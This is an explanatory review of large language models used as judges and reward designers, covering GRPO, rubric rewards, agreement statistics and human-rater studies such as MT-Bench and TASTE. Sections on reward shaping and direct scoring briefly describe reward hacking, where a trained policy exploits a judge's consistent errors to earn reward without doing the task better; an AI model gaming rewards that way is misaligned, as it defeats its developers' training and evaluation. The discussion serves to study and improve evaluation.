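# Large language models as automatic evaluators and reward designers: reliability, bias and cost

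## How language models come to grade work and set rewards

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers also use these models to assess work, most of it the output of other AI systems. A model in this role is called a judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as evaluating objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. The result can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

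People use a language model's verdicts to rank chatbots or check whether a new version of a system improves on the last. They also use them for training, by turning each verdict into a numerical reward that another system learns to increase. Alternatively, the language model can write a program that computes the grade instead of grading the work itself.

### Why grading is the bottleneck

A program can check some kinds of work exactly. It can compare a submitted answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on a piece of code. Training on such checks has worked well in those two fields, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an open-ended question in medicine or science has no comparable test. A good answer there has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe. According to *From Holistic Evaluation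 to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by explicit criteria, programs cannot check the vast majority of real-world tasks in this way. Older automatic measures are little help. BLEU and ROUGE, long the standard scores for translations and summaries, count the words that a text shares with a reference text, so a good answer in different words can score badly.

People can grade open-ended work, but it takes time and money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation the gold standard but also "exceptionally slow and costly". Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, put the cost of comparing two short summaries of a document, about 300 words of reading in all, at $0.67, based on the 2023 rates of Google Cloud's annotation service. That figure excludes rater training and any premium for expertise.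 A rater who can tell sound medical advice from unsound presumably charges much more.

In robot control, a simulator can report the position and speed of every joint, but somebody has to decide which of those quantities to reward and by how much. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the work of designing rewards grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

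### Policy, reward and update

Reinforcement learning trains a model or agent, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy attempts a task, such as writing an answer or moving a robot's arm, and some procedure assigns the attempt a number, called the reward. An update then slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the cycle repeats.

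When an untrained policy almost never reaches the goal by chance, nearly every attempt earns zero reward, so training has almost no signal for improving the policy. Designers then add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Any reward only approximates what the designer wants, so a policy can earn more reward without doing the intended task any better, which is called reward hacking.

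A common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt it runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of different answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge, a reward model or an exact check gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
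4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. A cap limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

In symbols, the advantage of answer *i* is

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four answers earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update pushes the policy towards the first two answers and away from the others. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what an average answer would earn. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network, but many more answers have to be graded.

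When a judge supplies the reward, overrating every answer by 0.1 does no harm, because the average also rises by 0.1. Shrinking the gaps in the example tenfold, to scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, does not change the advantages either. So if four answers are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the update responds to that noise as strongly as it would to a real difference in quality. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) describes the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case.

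GRPO can also require a very large number of grades. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass over the questions would produce about 9.2 million answers. A human rater who spent one minute on each answer would need more than 150,000 hours to read them all.

### Three ways to supply the signal

A language model can take over grading at three points. They differ in when the trainer has to call the model, which affects both the cost and the kind of error to expect. We can compare them using a run with 10,000 prompts and 16 answers to each.

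The most direct method is to have the model score each output as it is produced. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, trained small game-playing and negotiating agents this way. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (given as a few examples or a phrase), a written account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether that behaviour met the objective. A short program converted the reply into a reward of 1 or 0. Lee and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so an even split between 7 and 8 gives 7.5.

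Direct scoring puts the model calls inside the training loop. The imagined run needs 160,000 of them, and each update has to wait for its share to finish. To save on calls, Kwon and colleagues (2023) queried GPT-3 in batches for their simpler games, saved the replies and reused them as rewards. The advantage of direct scoring is that the judge always evaluates the policy's current output. But the policy also trains against the judge itself, so it can earn reward by exploiting any mistake the judge makes consistently.

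The second possibility is to use the language model as a labeller. It compares pairs of outputs before reinforcement learning begins, and its choices become the training data for a separate reward model, usually a smaller one. Lee and colleagues, for example, labelled with the large version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained the reward model from the extra-small version. A reward model gives each output a score r, and the standard way to fit it assumes that the scores predict the choices:

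probability that A beats B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. If the imagined run uses one pair per prompt and shows each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the first answer, it needs 20,000 calls to the large model, which is not needed after that.

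*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, treats AI labelling as replacing the probability that a person prefers output A with the probability that a model does. The results then depend on how closely the two probabilities agree and how the discrepancy affects the trained policy. The reward model adds errors of its own. It learns from the initial policy's outputs, and the policy's outputs become less like these as training proceeds. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". A trainer can collect new labels and refit it, but this takes time and requires some of the calls to the labelling model that the reward model had avoided.

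The last way is to have the language model write reward code. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes models that supply reward values from models that write a program to calculate them. *Text2Reward* (2023) takes the second approach, turning a plain-language goal and a compact description of the environment into a program that rewards partial progress. The program then computes the reward at every simulation step without further calls to the model. Some systems, such as Eureka, return to the model between training runs. Eureka generates 16 candidate programs in each of five rounds, for a total of 80 per search, no matter how many millions of simulated steps each program scores.

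Reward code can only use quantities that the environment exposes, such as distances, angles and speeds. It suits robots and games, but there is no obvious way to write a function that measures whether an essay persuades. A person can read the program to look for errors, but the same errors recur on every run, so a policy can learn to exploit them. A program written for one task also does not carry over to the next. Liang and colleagues base their main distinction on this limit, separating reward code for a single task from evaluators that take the task description as an input and can serve many tasks.

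### Where the methods came from

The oldest route is labelling, which began with human labellers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues judged it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward. They instead showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and fitted a reward model to the choices while the policy trained. Language-model developers adopted the method, typically collecting tens of thousands of human labels. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this feedback became a bottleneck as models grew. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* with a model's comparisons under a short list of written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Many of the other methods date from 2023.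 Kwon and colleagues used a prompted model as the reward that March, Text2Reward and Eureka had models write reward code in the autumn, and Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which a strong model grades chat assistants. Rubrics, which had been used mainly for evaluation, became a source of reward in 2025.

### Pairwise, pointwise and rubric judging

A judge also needs a question to answer, and three formats cover most of the practice. Take as the task a request to explain why a steel ship floats. A pairwise prompt shows the judge two answers and has it choose:

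> Here are two answers to the question "Why does a steel ship float?" Decide which one explains it better. Give a brief reason, then end with "1", "2" or "tie".

A pointwise prompt shows one answer and asks for a score:

> Here is an answer to the question "Why does a steel ship float?" Rate it for accuracy and clarity from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent). Reply with the number only.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for the task, and the judge marks each as met or not met:

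> Here is an answer to the question "Why does a steel ship float?" The answer must mention that the water pushes up on the hull with a force equal to the weight of the water displaced. Does it meet this requirement? Reply "yes" or "no".

Because the judge replies in a fixed format, a program can read the verdict. Any of the prompts can also include a reference answer for the judge to compare against, and Zheng and colleagues suggest doing this for subjects such as mathematics.

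Pairwise judging doesn't require the judge to apply an absolute scale consistently, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes 16. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss fine differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. The two formats tend to be used with different training methods. Comparisons are the natural data for fitting a reward model, while GRPO needs one number per answer, which a pointwise score or a rubric supplies directly.

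Turning rubric verdicts into that number takes a formula. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, a positive criterion earns its weight when the answer meets it, and a negative criterion, which describes a fault, earns the size of its weight when the answer avoids it:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs).

Here is a rubric for the ship question, with a judge's verdicts on one imagined answer:

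| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the upward force equal to the weight of displaced water | 5 | met |
| Explains that the air in the hull makes the ship less dense, on average, than water | 3 | not met |
| Contrasts the ship with a solid block of steel, which sinks | 2 | met |
| Claims that steel itself is lighter than water | −2 | avoided |

The answer scores 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 out of 12, which gives a reward of 0.75. If it had also included the claim that steel is lighter than water, it would have scored 7 out of 12, for a reward of 0.58.

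*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a different formula as standard. It subtracts the weight of each fault from the weight of the merits earned, divides by the total of the positive weights alone, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The same answer then scores 7/10 = 0.70, or 0.50 with the false claim. A blank answer earns 2/12 under the first formula, for avoiding the error, and nothing under the second. For any single prompt, the two scores differ only in scale and offset, which GRPO removes when it normalizes scores within a group. The choice of formula therefore affects GRPO training only when an answer's faults outweigh its merits and the second formula raises its negative score to zero.

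Under both formulas, meeting some criteria can make up for missing others, a property that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. An answer that never mentions displaced water, the central principle, but meets the two lesser criteria and avoids the error earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 out of 12. An answer that gives only the central principle and avoids the error also earns 5 + 2 = 7, so the reward does not train a policy to favour it over the first.

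A rubric can be turned into a reward without the weighted sum. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare two methods. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation leaves a record of which criteria earned the reward, but it requires more judgments. The paper's rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so grading 16 answers takes about 120 verdicts per prompt. If each verdict takes its own call, the imagined run of 10,000 prompts needs 1.2 million calls instead of 160,000.

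Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible on tasks that no program can check, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they introduce "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier". Training also depends on the quality of the criteria, which language models sometimes write. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, draft criteria from reference answers for about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. A third, GPT-4o-mini, then graded the answers of the model being trained.

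## Studies that compare judges with human raters

Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade the same outputs and counting how often the judge agrees with them. The agreement rate depends on who the raters are, how close the outputs are in quality and how the study handles ties. Differences in tie handling get little attention, but they account for much of the apparent conflict between published figures.

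### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

Later studies followed the design of MT-Bench, released in June 2023. Its 80 two-turn questions cover eight categories, from role-play to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models that ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes for the better of two answers or for a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

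Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a random question. The ranges cover the opening question and the follow-up.

| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 66% | 85% |
| One person with another | 63–67% | 81–82% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

The paper's well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other, comes from the right-hand column, which omits more than a third of the comparisons. On the opening questions, GPT-4 and a person gave different verdicts in roughly 457 of 1,343 comparisons. They picked opposite winners in only about 129 of those. In the rest, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. People disagreed with each other in much the same way.

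Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public question two anonymous models and pick the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the public 87% of the time and an early version of Claude 84% when ties were left out, but these figures fell to 64% and 53% when ties were counted. The gap widened because Claude had reversed its verdict or picked neither reply far more often, and the first count excluded those cases.

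Agreement also depends on how much the compared models differ in strength. On untied votes, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. A benchmark that compares GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B therefore contains many easy decisions. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's should expect agreement closer to 70%, because few of those decisions are easy.

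When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's judgments may have pointed out something the raters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive. The study has no independent answer key for checking which explanation is right.

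### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement comes from how often each rater uses each label. Suppose a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with no ties allowed:

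| | Judge prefers the first | Judge prefers the second |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers the first | 55 | 5 |
| Person prefers the second | 15 | 25 |

The person and the judge agree on 80 of 100 pairs, both choosing the first answer in 55 and the second in 25. The person chose the first answer 60% of the time and the judge 70%. If their choices were independent, both would pick the first answer in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and the second in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

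On MT-Bench, with ties counted and chance agreement taken as one third, GPT-4's 66% agreement with people gives a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's agreement with each other. With ties left out and chance agreement taken as one half, GPT-4's 85% gives 0.70, and people's 81% to 82% gives 0.62 to 0.64. Correcting for chance lowers every figure, but GPT-4 still agrees with a person about as well as another person does. Any judge's kappa on this benchmark should therefore be reported with the kappa between people.

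Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Its loader always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label is "first" on every item. A judge that is right 90% of the time picks "first" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is also 90% and kappa is zero. Unless the order is shuffled, kappa is zero for any judge with less than 100% accuracy.

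### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The broadest recent comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), ran 21 judges from nine providers through 118 evaluation runs and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges ranged from the small open model Qwen 3 8B to the strongest models available in April 2026. All ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The study suppressed or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the results may understate what some of them can do.

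The benchmarks use different kinds of label. The study reused 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with their original human verdicts, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench in shuffled order. JudgeBench has 350 pairs whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so it tests whether a judge picks the correct answer rather than whether it matches human preferences. It was hard when it was released. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a GPT-4o judge that wrote its own reference answer before comparing the two candidates scored 56.57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

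The table shows some of the judges. "Match" is the share of MT-Bench comparisons on which the judge agreed with the human verdict, excluding those that people called ties. Position bias is how far the share of wins for answers in one position is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Match, MT-Bench | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
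| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 0.013 |

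All 21 judges have a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but they range from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Across three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), kappa barely changes on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but rises on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

Rankings also change with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 goes from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on every list. Some of these changes are noise. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation that treats the comparisons as independent, each MT-Bench kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.03, so most differences in rank in the middle of that list mean little. The margin on JudgeBench is wider, perhaps ±0.08,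 because it has fewer items, but the gap there between Llama (0.28) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.88) is far too large to be noise.

The length result needs more caution than the paper's summary suggests. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues conclude that bias towards long answers has become a minor concern under standard pairwise prompts, though they warn that they used a single prompt. A bigger limitation is that the correlation does not control for quality. Fuller answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge might favour the longer one somewhat, and a correlation so close to zero is a little odd. Isolating the effect of length requires an experiment that lengthens an answer without improving it.

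### Ties and the missing 22 points

*Reliability without Validity* mainly claims that raw agreement overstates judges' ability by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, because it includes agreement by chance. The paper says that a judge with 85% raw agreement on that benchmark has a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the drop to the use of three balanced labels, which puts chance agreement near one third.

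The arithmetic doesn't work. With agreement of 0.85 and chance at one third,

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78.

Chance correction alone would lower 0.85 to 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 71%, which is impossible with balanced labels.

The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. By the paper's definition, the 85% excludes every comparison that people called a tie. Kappa seems to include ties, since the paper explains it in terms of three labels. If so, a kappa of 0.48, with chance agreement at one third, corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost the same as the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted.

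An imagined judge shows how this happens. Suppose people call 20 of 100 comparisons ties and split the other 80 evenly between the two answers. The judge never declares a tie, and picks the human winner in 68 of the 80:

- On the 80 untied comparisons, it agrees 68/80 = 85% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.70.
- On all 100, it agrees 68% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 40%, so kappa is 0.47.

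Correcting for chance therefore lowers the 85% by 15 points, and including ties lowers it by another 23. The split is roughly the same for the real judges. Their average match on MT-Bench is 0.83, which would give a kappa of 0.66 on untied comparisons, a drop of 17 points. The average drop in the paper is 38.6 points, so ties probably account for about 22 of them. RewardBench has no tied labels, and its reported drop of about 10 points is close to the 9 expected from the chance correction.

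The paper also attributes the largest drop, on MT-Bench, to balanced labels, which it says raise chance agreement. This explanation is backwards. Chance agreement is 33% with three equally common labels and 50% with two, so the correction should lower a given score less on MT-Bench than on the others.

Raw agreement is still not a good measure, and the recommendation to report kappa is sound as long as both numbers cover the same items. But the result means that these judges usually pick the same answer as people when people see a clear winner, and are much worse at recognising that two answers are about equally good. This weakness may matter little for a leaderboard that averages thousands of comparisons, because arbitrary choices between equal answers tend to cancel out. It matters more in training, because GRPO amplifies small score differences even between equally good answers.

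A kappa near 0.48 does not necessarily show poor judging, since people agreed with each other at 0.45 to 0.50 in the original study. The two studies measure agreement somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but the 2026 judges seem to agree with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

### Repeating a judgment, and changing the judge

Norman and colleagues tested whether judges give the same verdicts when rerun, running 17 of their judges three to five times on the same items. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa that can handle several runs at once. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

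A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat score on MT-Bench, 0.992, but also the largest position bias, 0.192. This means that answers in one position won about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a repeat score of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a perfect repeat score, so a high repeat score alone doesn't show that a judge is evaluating the content of the answers.

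The position bias figure is an average, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 has a position bias of only 0.020 for this reason, even though it changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was reversed, almost as often as Qwen. It also had the lowest repeat score, 0.888, so some of those changes were probably random variation. The share of verdicts that change is more useful to someone who cares about individual decisions. On average that share rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell to about 2%. Presumably those two could usually tell which answer was correct, which doesn't depend on the order.

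Judges are less consistent across repeated runs when sampling is random and the answers are closely matched. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times on each of 29 tasks at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the task. Half the tasks had rates of about 5% or less, while eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each judge. On one reasoning task, the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the trials.

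The answers in this experiment were nearly equal in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 when the judges scored them separately on a scale of 1 to 10. Yagubyan deliberately chose such pairs as a stress test, and some instability is desirable when a judge has no good reason to prefer either answer. The order of the answers also varied from trial to trial, so the 13.6% combines random variation with any effect of position. A benchmark that records one verdict per pair would still report many of these choices as real preferences.

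Repetition helps with this. A majority vote over 11 trials recovered the verdict of all 50 trials with 95% probability on average, though the least stable tasks needed 15. But repetition only establishes one judge's usual verdict. The two judges agreed on 76% of the tasks (a kappa of 0.51), even though they came from the same company. With 29 tasks, the 76% could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases that Yagubyan tried. So a user who runs one judge many times may mistake a stable verdict for an accurate one, even when another judge or wording would have led to the other answer.

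### Specialists as the standard

Graduate students can compare chatbot answers about travel or elementary mathematics, but for medicine or research, the human ratings have to come from specialists, who are expensive and don't always agree.

Developers use a judge to avoid paying for human labels, but they need human labels to find out whether the judge is any good. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, note that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, and propose choosing more carefully which items to send to the specialist. The judge and several other language models score every item, which is cheap, and a program measures how closely the judge agrees with the other models over the whole collection. The program then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows and keeps the one on which this agreement is closest to its level for the whole collection.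 The specialist labels only that subset.

Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. On MedVAL, a medical dataset, it saved about $1,042. The method assumes that if a subset is typical of how models agree with each other, it is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. This assumption seems most doubtful when all the models share a misunderstanding that the specialist does not, which is when a developer most needs the specialist.

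Research proposals are a harder test, since even specialists may not know which idea will work. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench to test whether language models can tell a methodologically sound research idea from a flawed one before anyone works on it. It contains 1,099 real proposals, with labels derived from reviewers' comments. A reviewer who has read a finished paper knows more than someone who sees only the plan, so Ho and colleagues also had experts judge 327 of the proposals from their text alone.

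The most detailed study of specialist disagreement comes from AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

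Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the part of the data where agreement was higher. They kept pairs on which one researcher had reported strong confidence after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and they let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs.

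They estimate human performance on these pairs at 77%. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the first rater's discussion and checked whether the higher score went to the same proposal as the first rater's. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the others scored between 41% and the high fifties. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance and the other scores were consistent with guessing. Fable 5 improved when allowed to reason for longer, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

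Part of the failure seems to arise because the models dwelt on how well a proposal answered its motivating question, although the rubric told both researchers and models not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, not far below the human estimate. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals came from the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that some of the gap comes from models focusing on the wrong thing, which might be fixable, rather than from a complete inability to assess research.

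The test conditions may also have limited how well the researchers and Fable 5 could perform. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule in the paper, which gave researchers 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. A researcher deciding whether to spend four months on a project would surely take longer.

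### What a match with raters is evidence of

Disagreement among human raters limits how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose each pair of answers has a winner that most people would choose, and each rater independently chooses it with probability *q*. Two raters agree if both choose it or both miss it, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². People on MT-Bench agreed 81% of the time on untied votes, which gives *q* ≈ 0.89. In this model, a judge that always chose the popular answer would agree with an individual rater only about 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, which corresponds to choosing the popular answer about 94% of the time.

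GPT-4 could therefore agree with people more often than they agreed with each other without having better judgment, as long as it applied their shared preferences more consistently than any one of them did. Real raters are less independent than this explanation assumes, and some pairs are harder to judge than others. But the ceiling on agreement leaves better models almost no room to score higher, which probably explains why MT-Bench no longer separates judges. GPT-4 scored 85% in 2023, and the best of the 21 judges in 2026 also scored 85%, counted slightly differently.

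Baig and colleagues recorded the raters' discussions and sorted their disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. These mistakes can be corrected, and a judge that avoids them would be more accurate than the raters while agreeing with them less. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. One of them may turn out to be right, but the label can't be used to tell which. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, so these cases may have no right answer.

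The often-quoted rise in agreement from 53% to 68% compares all the original scores with only the strongly confident ones after discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53% to 49%. Among strongly confident scores, it rose from 59% to 68%, based on fewer than 80 comparisons. Filtering by confidence therefore seems to have contributed at least as much to the quoted rise as discussion did. The 77% likewise describes agreement on the clearest cases, so a developer who wants a judge for ordinary proposals would have a much less certain standard to test it against.

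High agreement is also weak evidence when the raters cannot assess the work. If nine in ten raters miss a subtle error in a proof and the judge misses it too, the judge will agree with 90% of the raters and be wrong. Norman and colleagues' data show that matching people's preferences and recognising correct work are separable abilities. Llama 3.3 70B was among the judges closest to human preference on MT-Bench and among the worst at identifying the correct answer on JudgeBench. A developer who had checked it only against the human votes would have rated it above GPT-5.4.

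In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the answers it was grading misled it. When it first worked out its own solution and was then given that solution as a reference, the failures fell to three. Its high agreement with graduate students on the benchmark as a whole did not reveal the problem.

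A judge can also agree more closely with human raters by learning about the raters themselves. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier ratings, the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Such shortcuts help predict the researcher's next score, but they don't show whether the technique works.

*TasteVal* (2026) instead leaves raters out of the scoring and compares the research judgment of AI systems and human experts by how their experiments turn out. This skill differs from predicting what colleagues will think of a proposal, so a model's score on TASTE may not predict its performance on *TasteVal*. The approach needs experiments that finish quickly and have a measurable outcome. Much safety research concerns systems that do not exist yet, and the only labels available for it may be the opinions of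 a few specialists, who agree about half the time.

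## Controlled tests for bias

Comparisons with human raters measure how often a judge is wrong but seldom reveal why. To find a cause, researchers change one feature of the judge's prompt that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, their formatting or the author's name, and count how many verdicts change. Since the rest of the prompt stays the same, any changes beyond the judge's random variation must be due to that feature. Researchers don't need to know which answer is better, because a reliable judge would give the same verdict both times.

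### Reversing the order

To test for position bias, a researcher shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the same answer each time, the order did not decide the verdict. If it picks whichever answer came first, neither verdict is evidence about quality. The usual correction, as in the original MT-Bench study, is to run both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

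Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, applied this correction to 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the verdicts changed as follows:

| | First answer wins | Second answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, original order only | 214 | 174 | 12 |
| Judge, both orders, conflicts recorded as ties | 180 | 166 | 54 |
| People | 158 | 145 | 97 |

Ties rose by 42, so roughly 11% of the judge's 388 decisions depended on the order of the answers. Answers originally shown first lost 34 wins, while those shown second lost only 8, so Gemini tended to favour the first answer.

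The correction brought the judge's tie count closer to the human count but raised agreement only from 66.0% to 66.7%. The judge newly matched the human verdict on 19 pairs and stopped matching it on 16. Many of the new ties were evidently on pairs where people had picked a winner.

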